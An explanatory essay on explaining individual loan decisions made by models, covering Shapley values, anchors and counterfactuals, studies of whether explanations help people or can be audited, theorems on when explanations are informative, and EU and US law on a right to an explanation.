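Even so, most of the disagreement probably comes from a real difference between the models, not from faulty explanations. The second lender ignores income and approves anyone with low debt or a long history. Both lenders approve the applicant with all three advantages. Her Shapley values for income, debt and history, in that order, are +11/24, +2/24 and +2/24 for the first lender, and 0, +1/8 and +1/8 for the second. Income ranks first for one lender and last for the other, and both rankings are right, because only the first lender would turn her down if she lost her steady income.

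Two models that give the same output for every possible input have identical Shapley values if the baseline and the method of removing features are also the same. The models in the study agreed only on the labels of the tested cases, so they could differ in the scores behind those labels and in their outputs for everyone else. It would be a mistake to treat one model's attribution as a fact about the person, or about income in general.

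### Explanations designed to mislead

A company that controls both a model and its explanations can mislead people on purpose. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model could discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP attributed its outputs to harmless features. Both methods run the model on altered cases, which often look unlike real ones. A model that detects this difference can be built to discriminate only in real cases, so the explanation describes only its behaviour on the altered ones. The same trick could defeat a deletion test that used similar cases.

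Suppose the rejected applicants suspect this and pool their explanations to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data such an audit needs. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's output and an explanation for each, but can't run the model on other cases. Each explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model's outputs inside that region. For an anchor, the region is everyone who meets its conditions, and the rule predicts the same output for all of them.

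To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases in the region it covers. The explanation "high debt and short history" covers a quarter of all applicants, so a sample of 100 people includes about 25 to check it against. If an explanation covers only one applicant in a million, even a sample of 10,000 will probably contain nobody else it applies to, and the company could make it up with little risk of being caught.

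Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the fraction of the population in the smallest region. They also describe an auditing procedure that succeeds, apart from logarithmic factors, with about this many cases:

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here γ is the error rate at which an explanation counts as bad, ε₁ is the auditor's leeway in applying that limit, and ε₂ is the acceptable error in the estimated proportion of bad explanations.

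Regions can become tiny when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule in a ball-shaped region either is wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that bound is less than one case in a billion.

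These are worst-case results, so some models and explanations will be easier to audit. They also don't cover Shapley values, which have no region to check. The main restriction is that the auditor can't choose which cases to run. Yadav (2022), in *XAudit*, studied auditors who can, and found that counterfactual explanations helped them greatly. If the model is a weighted sum, for example, the direction from a case to the nearest case with the other output reveals the relative weights of all the features at once. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

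### Do people predict the model better?

A faithful explanation may still fail to help anyone understand the model. Researchers often test this by asking people to predict a model's outputs.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran such an experiment online with 335 people, using models that each took five features to predict wine quality, forest type or income. One group saw no explanations, another saw how important each feature was, and a third saw attributions that also showed which label each feature favoured. Everyone practised on cases with feedback and then made 72 test predictions.

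The groups that practised with explanations predicted the models' outputs significantly better than the group that practised without them, even when they could no longer see the explanations. When people could see explanations during the test, those with attributions again did significantly better than those with no explanations, and marginally better than those who saw only importance. The exact pattern varied between datasets.

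Visible attributions make the task much easier, because people can compare the bars on each side and read off the answer without understanding the model. According to the researchers' analysis, everyone with visible attributions who wasn't guessing at random did this. The improvement that remained without explanations is therefore better evidence that people understood the model. That improvement may not apply to everyone, though, because the researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check.

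The best format also seems to depend on the model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people global explanations as weights, decision trees or both. Weights helped most with wine quality, and trees with telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. People also found it harder to change an output than to predict one.

Baer and colleagues tested whether it matters that an explanation is correct. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. The answer depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured highlight was supposed to show where to look. The highlight covered the right stretch completely for one group, and overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew how accurate each highlight was. After 20 practice curves with feedback,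 everyone classified 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern. Because every group saw highlights, the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none.

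With the worst highlights, people predicted the AI barely better than chance on average, but 37% still agreed that they understood how it worked. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed.

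## Whether a true explanation tells the reader anything new

Suppose the lender tells the rejected applicant that she didn't get a loan because the model returned "reject". This is true, so it would pass any fair test of faithfulness, but she already knew it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, propose a further condition: an explanation should narrow down what the model could do in other cases. Their definition compares three sets of models:

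- A: every model that the reader thinks the lender might be using.
- B: the models in A that give this output for this case.
- C: the models in B that also fit the explanation.

An explanation is non-trivial if C is smaller than B, so that the reader can rule out at least one model. Being informative takes more. Draw a random sample S of cases from the population and list every pattern of outputs that the models in B could give on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that the models in C can't produce all of those patterns:

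Pr( C|S ⊊ B|S ) > 0

Here B|S and C|S are the patterns that each set of models can produce on the sample.

Decision trees show that an explanation can be non-trivial but uninformative. A tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient at the applicant's values is almost certainly zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at one of her values, such as a debt of $8,412.16. But moving that threshold by less than a cent gives a tree that isn't ruled out and has the same output as the original for everyone in the sample.

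Whether a true explanation adds anything new also depends on what the reader already knows. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum, she can work out the whole model from her output and the gradient. If she also knows the weights, the gradient adds nothing.

### Counting the rules that the applicant can exclude

Suppose the applicant knows only that the lender applies some yes/no rule to the three features. There are eight types of applicant and two possible outputs for each, which makes 2⁸ = 256 rules, and 128 of them reject her. Further information reduces that number:

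| What she learns besides her rejection | Rules left |
|---|---|
| The model returned "reject" | 128 |
| Low debt alone would have reversed it | 64 |
| "Short history" is an anchor with a precision of exactly 3/4 | 48 |
| High debt and short history are a sufficient reason | 36 |
| They are the only sufficient reason | 16 |
| Her Shapley values against the whole population are +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 | 1 |

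The counterfactual settles the output for one more type of applicant, which halves the number of rules. The sufficient reason also settles one more type, because the model must reject people who have none of the three advantages. That leaves 64 rules. But a sufficient reason is a smallest set, so high debt alone can't be enough for rejection. The rule must therefore approve at least one of the two types with high debt and a long history, which allows three of the four possible pairs of outputs. A short history alone can't be enough either, so three pairs are also possible for the two types with a short history and low debt. The last two types, with low debt and a long history, can have any of the four pairs, so 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 rules remain.

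Under 12 of those 36 rules, low debt alone would not have got her the loan. To be sure that it would have, she would also have to know that there is no other sufficient reason.

The Shapley values identify the lender's rule completely. They add up to −3/8, so the rule must approve exactly three types. Among such rules, the largest possible value for steady income is +5/24, and it occurs only when the approved types are the other three types with steady income. Hardly any applicant would work this out, but Günther and colleagues' definition requires only that the information be there, whether or not anyone can extract it.

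### From eight types of applicant to infinitely many

Counting the rules it eliminates makes the counterfactual look more useful than it is. If the model had 20 yes/no features, learning the output for one more type would again halve the number of possible rules, but the outputs for more than a million types would still be unknown.

With continuous features, such as an exact amount of debt, there are infinitely many types, so a finite random sample will almost certainly contain nobody with exactly the values in the counterfactual. If we assume nothing about the model, it might approve someone with a debt of $5,000.00 and reject the same person at $4,999.99. A reader who is told that $5,000.00 would have been low enough then learns nothing about the model's decisions on the people in the sample.

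The continuous case is a better guide to what an applicant learns, even though lenders record debt in cents and credit history in months, and so have a finite number of applicant types. The counterfactual would therefore be informative under the definition, but it would settle the decision for only one of a very large number of types.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a known grid, provided that applicants can fall in any cell. If two features always move together, SHAP can be uninformative even for these models. With independent removal, the shares can then depend on the model's outputs for people who don't exist, and the reader learns nothing about its outputs for real applicants.

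### Explanations that leave every possibility open

The main theorems concern continuous features spread over the whole range of possible values:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | The slope is limited and so is how fast it can change; or the polynomial's degree and coefficients are limited |
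| SHAP, independent removal | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, for precision below 1 | The precision is exactly 1; or the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth; any continuous function | It is provably the nearest one; or the tree has a known maximum depth |

The negative proofs all start with an arbitrary model that gives the applicant's output. They then construct a second model that has the same outputs on the sample and also fits the explanation she received. If this is always possible, the explanation doesn't rule out any pattern of outputs on the sample.

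For gradients, we can build a function that has the real model's gradient at the applicant but matches the other model on everyone in the sample. The function equals the real model near the applicant, equals the other model outside a ball around the applicant small enough to contain nobody from the sample, and joins the two smoothly in between. This is possible even if the slope is limited, because a tiny, rapid ripple can change the gradient at one point without making the function steep anywhere. Limiting how fast the slope can change prevents it, because the gradient then constrains the model's outputs for some distance around the applicant.

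The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP averages over the whole population. An applicant's Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. With continuous features, a random sample almost certainly contains no such case. We can therefore build a tree that keeps the real outputs for every case that shares a value with her, and puts each person in the sample in a tiny box whose output we choose freely. Changing the output in some unused region then restores the original average.

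This holds even for models that add a separate amount for each feature, although SHAP recovers those amounts exactly. The applicant learns how much her debt of $8,412.16 contributed to her score compared with the average, but nothing about what a debt one dollar higher would contribute.

Anchors fail to be informative because they allow exceptions. Suppose a rule is an anchor for rejection with a precision of 95%, the level Ribeiro and colleagues required. The model may approve the other 5% of people who meet the rule's conditions, and they could be anywhere in the region the rule covers. Boxes around any finite number of people can be made small enough to fit within that 5%, so the model might approve everyone else in the sample who meets the conditions. An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% allows no exceptions, so it is informative.

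The sufficient reasons that a solver proves can qualify as perfect anchors, but only if they are stated as ranges, such as "debt above $5,000", because a list of exact amounts covers practically nobody. The usual anchor software can't guarantee that an anchor is perfect, since it estimates precision from samples and might miss a rare exception.

An ordinary counterfactual shows an applicant one changed version of her case that gets a different output. If it is provably the nearest such case, she also learns that the model gives every closer case the same output as hers. Practical software searches for a close case without proving that it is the closest, so she doesn't learn this about the region around her case. Searching for the nearest case along one feature at a time doesn't establish it either, because that checks only a few lines through the region.

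Even a provably nearest counterfactual may not contain the information an applicant wants. It guarantees that the model rejects everyone who differs from her by less than the suggested change, but it doesn't guarantee approval for anyone who changes slightly more than suggested.

Günther and colleagues assume that the lender computes each explanation exactly, so these results don't depend on a dishonest lender or poor software. An estimate of an explanation can't contain information that the exact one lacks.

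### What a lender would have to add

Applicants usually read more into a counterfactual than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank rejects her and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more, but neither assumption follows from the counterfactual.

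The lender could make such assumptions safe by disclosing the most the model's score can change with debt and how far the suggested case scores above the approval threshold. Suppose the score can't change by more than 0.01 for each $1,000 of debt, and the suggested case scores 0.05 above the threshold. Then a debt within $5,000 of the suggested amount would also lead to approval, if nothing else changed.

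Knowing a tree's maximum depth helps less directly. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, the end points that determine its output. Some patterns of outputs on a sample need all eight. If the tree must also give the other output for the case in a counterfactual, no leaf is left for it, so the reader can exclude that pattern. But a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and excluding a pattern this way might take a sample of about a thousand people with suitable features. The explanation would count as informative but be of little use to an applicant. Günther and colleagues leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to later work.

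In the loan example, an explanation would tell our applicant much more if the lender guaranteed that an advantage never counts against anyone. Only 20 of the 256 rules satisfy this guarantee, and 14 of them reject her. Learning that high debt and a short history are a sufficient reason leaves five rules, and under all five she would get the loan by fixing either one alone. Without the guarantee, the same explanation left 36 rules and didn't ensure that either change would work.

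Alternatively, the lender could say how far the explanation itself holds. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative once the lender adds a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. This is true even if the model could be any smooth function with a limited slope.

Their proposed explanation cards put this kind of information into plain language. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant for having no savings, and his card recommends opening a savings account with 100 Deutsche Marks. The advice holds for any larger amount, whatever his housing and other credits. But it holds only as long as he doesn't open a checking account, and a change in his job or number of dependants might also invalidate it. An applicant who saw only the counterfactual could easily open a checking account at the same time, unaware of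 that condition.

### Ten thousand explanations instead of one

In the cases above, many explanations together are no more informative than one. Günther and colleagues prove that, for the same unrestricted classes of models, any finite number of gradients, Shapley values or ordinary counterfactuals is still uninformative, and so is any finite number of imperfect anchors that don't overlap.

The same constructions work almost unchanged for many explanations. With ten thousand gradients, we draw ten thousand balls that don't touch. With ten thousand sets of Shapley values, more cases share an exact feature value with an explained case, but a random sample still almost certainly misses all of them. The result therefore also applies to summaries of the explanations, such as averaged SHAP values.

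Imperfect anchors that overlap can be an exception. Suppose 40% of applicants have a debt above $10,000 and 20% have a debt above $20,000. One rejected applicant's anchor is "debt above $10,000", with a precision of 90%, and another's is "debt above $20,000", with a precision of 80%. The model therefore accepts 10% of the applicants covered by the first anchor and 20% of those covered by the second, which is 4% of all applicants in both cases. Since everyone covered by the second anchor is also covered by the first, these are the same applicants. The model therefore rejects practically everyone with a debt between $10,000 and $20,000, although neither anchor guaranteed this by itself.

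The theorem compares the explanations with the outputs for the same cases, which the reader already has. An auditor with ten thousand rejections on file may learn a good deal from the decisions alone, especially if she can assume that the model is fairly simple. Without an assumption of that kind, adding an explanation to each decision doesn't let her rule out any behaviour that the decisions hadn't already ruled out.

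### Attributions compared with random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues had already reached a related result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It covers attribution methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete (the shares add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear (they satisfy Shapley's additivity axiom). If the model could come from a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

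To see how completeness can cause this, suppose a score depends only on how long someone has been in their job. The feature's share must then equal the person's score minus the average score. Two models can have the same average and give the same score at three years, even if the score rises after that in one model and falls in the other. The share at three years is identical under both models, so a borrower who has been in her job that long can't tell from it whether staying another year would raise or lower her score.

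The plain gradient would settle that question for a very small change, since it is positive in one model and negative in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover gradients, because they aren't complete. Günther and colleagues' theorems do, but they concern what the gradient implies for other people in a random sample. Günther and colleagues' results also extend to anchors and counterfactuals. Bilodeau and colleagues test whether an attribution can answer a particular question, and recommend running the model repeatedly once that question is precise enough. For the borrower, that would mean entering four years and looking at the score.

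Enouen and Liu (2025) reply in *InstaSHAP* that such tests treat a Shapley value as a single number. Calculating a feature's share at every value the feature can take gives a curve, which shows whether the share rises or falls near three years. They think SHAP's real limitation is that it handles interactions between features badly, and tests that change only one feature can't reveal this.

This is a good defence of SHAP for an analyst who can plot the whole curve, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives only her own numbers. It also doesn't conflict with Günther and colleagues' result about many explanations, because a curve contains infinitely many of them. A finite set of points determines the curve between them only if we can assume that the curve doesn't change abruptly.

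Some problems with attributions remain when the model is restricted. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it recommends giving shares to groups of features instead. The loan model's Shapley values have a similar weakness without any correlation. They identify the rule uniquely, but someone who reads them in the obvious way will get the wrong approval rate when only some of the applicant's values are known.

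### Does an explanation have to cover other people?

Günther and colleagues require information about other cases because people use explanations to predict what a model will do elsewhere. A doctor who sees that blood pressure accounts for a large share of a patient's risk score may expect the score to fall if the patient's blood pressure does. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the more general reason that someone who asks "why?" probably faces a decision for which causal information is relevant, even if the person answering doesn't know which decision it is. Woodward's account also supports the requirement, since a claim that an output depended on debt is also a claim about what the output would be if the debt were different.

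But a claim about one altered case may be all the reader needs. If our applicant could repay exactly the suggested amount tomorrow and reapply with nothing else changed, the counterfactual would answer her question. The definition still counts it as uninformative, because a random sample would almost certainly not contain the altered case. The counterfactual becomes unreliable if she has to wait two years before reapplying, or if she wants to advise a friend with slightly different finances. Similarly, if changing only an applicant's race changes her output, then race made a difference to it, however the model treats everyone else. That explanation can be exactly what she needs to challenge the decision, even though it is uninformative under the same definition.

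The definition is also limited to what the reader can exclude with certainty, while most people act on probabilities. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, instead value an explanation by how much it can be expected to improve a specified decision. They distinguish the most any user could gain from it, the part of that gain people's existing judgement doesn't already provide, and how much people's decisions actually improve when they see it. An explanation that excludes nothing could still have value by this standard if it made some models less likely.

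But probabilities help only a reader who has some reason to expect certain models more than others. If our applicant considers all 128 rules equally likely, learning that low debt would have been enough raises her chance of approval with low debt from 1/2 to 1, but the chance for every other type of applicant stays at 1/2. She can draw conclusions about similar people only if she thinks the model probably treats similar people alike.

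*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) provides some evidence for this. It finds that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, and that even a modest reduction in this bias can make them perform much worse on new data. Someone who knows that the lender trained a neural network in the ordinary way might therefore reasonably expect a debt just below the suggested amount to be acceptable too.

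That expectation does not always hold. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a common type of model for tabular data, whose output changes back after a tiny step away from the counterfactual. A lender that wants to mislead people can also deliberately choose a model that behaves differently from typical trained networks. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability, rather than certainty, to future research.

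They also limit their theorems to tabular data and leave text and language models for later. They treat being informative as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful in high-stakes decisions. They don't object to using uninformative explanations as rough guides when exploring data or debugging a model, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. An engineer who suspects from a LIME explanation that a classifier is relying on snow can test this on photographs of huskies without snow, but a loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model to check what she has inferred.

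## What the law accepts as an explanation of one decision

In some places a rejected applicant has a legal right to an explanation, and a court may have to decide whether "high debt and short history" is good enough. The main European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low.

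### A refused phone contract

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the score was produced. The company had argued that the rest was a trade secret, and it gave her nothing more after the ruling. Vienna's city council was responsible for enforcing the ruling but decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

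Vienna's Administrative Court then noticed that the score CK had received showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet seemed to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal. To let her check, the court's expert recommended disclosing her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

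The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what should happen if this would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

The CJEU held that CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complicated calculations don't excuse the company from explaining, and it must enable CK to understand which of her data it used. If the score it sent her differs from the one that led to the refusal, it must also explain the difference.

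As one example of what might be enough, the judges said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although "how far" suggests more than a single changed case.

The objection to formulas and traces is that people can't follow them, so the three-step trace of our loan model might well pass, but the trace of Nubank's model certainly wouldn't. "High debt and short history, and fixing either would have been enough" is concise and true, but it omits the applicant's income, which the lender used even though it made no difference to the output. The CJEU requires the lender to disclose the data it used, so the lender should list income without presenting it as a reason for the rejection.

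The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A judge may therefore see a formula that CK never sees and could use it to check the company's explanation, but the ruling doesn't require that CK be able to check the explanation herself.

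The CJEU had already ruled in 2023 that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on its scores, according to *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Matheson. The ruling closed another gap, because a lender might otherwise have said that it only received a score, and the agency that it only calculated one.

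### Four legal wordings

Other laws describe the explanation differently, and each wording suits a different notion of influence.

| Law | What the person must learn | Notion of influence that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as the CJEU interprets it | The procedure and principles applied to their data; how far different data would have changed the result may be enough | Counterfactual explanation |
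| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | Global explanation for the logic, any local explanation for the effects |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Sufficient reason, or the largest shares |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Shares, ranked against a baseline |

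The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that it covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. A lender therefore can't avoid the directive by having an employee approve the result, as it might under the GDPR. But Górski finds it unclear what "logic" and "effects" mean, since they could cover anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas.

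Some courts have taken a narrow view of the similar words in the GDPR. Górski cites a 2023 ruling in which Amsterdam's court of appeal required a company to disclose only aggregate weights, which describe how much each factor matters over all cases. Such weights would mislead our applicant. Income has the largest effect over all eight types, but her loan was refused because of her debt and credit history.

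Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on high-risk systems, such as credit scoring or hiring software. It applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 should matter more in areas such as hiring, especially where a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions don't apply.

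It is not clear when Article 86 takes effect. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The regulation postponed the date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the part of the Act on remedies, not the part that sets requirements for high-risk systems, so the delay may or may not cover it.

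US law is older and more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give the real reasons, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with credit. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of credit history" would be acceptable.

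The commentary also suggests two methods for choosing the reasons when a lender adds up points for each factor, and the lender may use either. It can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods are attributions with different baselines, and they can rank the factors differently. Suppose she gets 10 points for her debt and 20 for her credit history. If all applicants average 30 and 50, her history comes first, with a shortfall of 30 points against 20. If people who only just passed average 45 on both, her debt comes first, with a shortfall of 35 against 25.

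Like other shares, principal reasons don't show people what would have changed the decision. If the lender told the man with none of the three advantages only that he lacked a steady income, he could get a steady income and still be refused the loan.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, issued guidance on how these duties apply to complex models. The bureau warned lenders that they couldn't use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons, or tick the nearest item on its sample form if that wasn't the real reason. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025. Regulation B still requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons, but lenders now have less official advice on what counts as specific when a model uses hundreds of features.

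### Fixing the problem or contesting the decision

Someone who receives a compliant explanation might accept that the decision was right and change her circumstances, which researchers call recourse, or she might contest the decision by arguing that it was wrong and should be reversed. The CJEU regards enabling people to contest decisions as the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation.

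Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations are poor tools for contesting a decision. They judge a decision by the lender's own aims and distinguish two ways it can be wrong.

A lender wants to approve people who will repay. If it rejects someone who would have repaid, the decision is normatively incorrect. But nobody can observe future repayment, so the lender sets a threshold τ and approves an applicant with features *x* if

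P(repays | x) > τ

A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule using the true probability and the applicant's true features. With a threshold of 80%, it is epistemically correct to reject an applicant whose features give her a 70% chance of repaying, even if she would have repaid. In practice, the lender has only a model's estimate of the probability and the data on file, and either can be wrong.

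Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of complaint, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Relevant facts that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this person's features justify | Wrong data on file, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
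| Somewhere contestability | The decision for some similar case is epistemically incorrect | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability for some similar case is wrong | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Only the first two are grounds for reversing the decision. Most models make mistakes somewhere near any given case, so finding one is weak evidence about the case itself.

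### Errors somewhere nearby

An explanation alone can't show that a decision was wrong, because it describes the model and not the borrowers. People have to compare it with their own sense of how lending should work. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that each of three common intuitions is correct and prove how much follows when an explanation conflicts with it.

One intuition is that nearly identical people should get the same decision. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a lender would have approved a rejected applicant if her debt had been one dollar lower. The intuition implies that at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval, in which case the lender was right to reject her.

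Another is that a change for the better shouldn't hurt. Suppose LIME gives income a negative coefficient. If features are sampled independently and the surrogate's average squared error is smaller than the variance of income's term in the weighted sum, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. This is weaker than the result for counterfactuals, because the errors may not affect any decision. For example, if the estimated chance of repaying drops from 40% to 38% as income rises, and the threshold is 80%, the lender rejects applicants at both income levels and may be right to do so.

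People also believe that certain facts should be enough for approval, such as ten years in a steady job. Suppose an anchor shows that high debt leads to rejection with a precision of 95%, and more than 5% of the nearby cases have both high debt and ten years in a steady job. The anchor's exceptions can't cover all of these cases, so the model must reject some people it should approve. If the belief allows no exceptions, a rejected applicant with ten years in a steady job could work out that her own rejection was wrong without the anchor.

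Real intuitions also have exceptions. A lender can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only one of them can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes may come from volatile self-employment. When an intuition is wrong, an explanation that conflicts with it doesn't even show that there is an error nearby.

### Three better kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose evidence about the person's own case instead. One source is disagreement between models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and a different choice could have produced an equally accurate model that approves her. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times, and 70 of the models reject her while 30 approve her. If rejection is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 70% are. Either way, a model drawn at random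 from this process has roughly a 30% chance or more of being wrong about her. In general:

P(decision is epistemically incorrect) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that reject)

This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

It is useful information, but it's a weaker reason to reverse a decision than it looks. The smaller of two shares can't exceed one half, so the formula never guarantees that a rejection is more likely wrong than right. An approval made on the same 70–30 split may be wrong for the same reason. Even if all 100 models reject an applicant, the rejection may be wrong, because they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

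Wrong data give our applicant a stronger ground for challenging the rejection. If the lender has recorded someone else's debt under her name, she can prove that her own debt is low and ask the lender to run the model again. The model then approves her, and the lender can't defend the rejection without doubting its own model. For this she needs to see the data on file and the model's output for the corrected values. The GDPR gives her access to the data, and the CJEU treats that access as a right separate from the explanation.

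The third kind is evidence about something the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. In support of allowing such evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are accurate, considering more evidence doesn't increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

This is true of the number of errors when the threshold is 50%, but it can be false when the threshold is stricter. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and everyone in some group has a 92% chance. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 8% of them. New evidence then shows that half the group has a 99% chance and the other half 85%. The lender now rejects the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 43% of the group. It has still done better by its own standards, because a 90% threshold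 implies that an unpaid loan is nine times as bad as rejecting someone who would have repaid. So extra evidence serves the lender's aims but can cause more people to be wrongly rejected.

The applicant would have to persuade the lender that the new evidence matters, because the model has no input for it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate. They also accept that lenders would face costs, such as those of training extra models and reading what applicants send in.

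They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. Article 22 lets people express their point of view, and the preamble calls for correcting inaccurate data and minimising errors. In their view, a lender that provides only a standard explanation hasn't done enough to comply. This goes further than the CJEU, which was prepared to let the Vienna court accept something like a counterfactual.

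### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, such as discrimination, but counterfactuals are strongest when they support these objections. Huang and Grote give the example "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", which is grounds for a challenge however accurate the model is.

The person has to receive the right counterfactual, though. Suppose Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. Software that looks for the smallest change may report only the extra year. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change. Being white or being a man might also not have been enough alone, while being a white man would have been. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination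 of protected features, and with five yes/no features there are 31.

Advice and evidence of discrimination also tend to involve different features, so one counterfactual will rarely provide both. A company that chooses which to give has an obvious reason to prefer the advice.

Counterfactuals are much less reliable for finding wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. She'll spot the mistake if the bank tells her that a ratio below some figure would have been enough and her real ratio is already below it, but not if it tells her that a longer employment record would have been enough. Asking her to confirm the data on file is easier and catches every such error.

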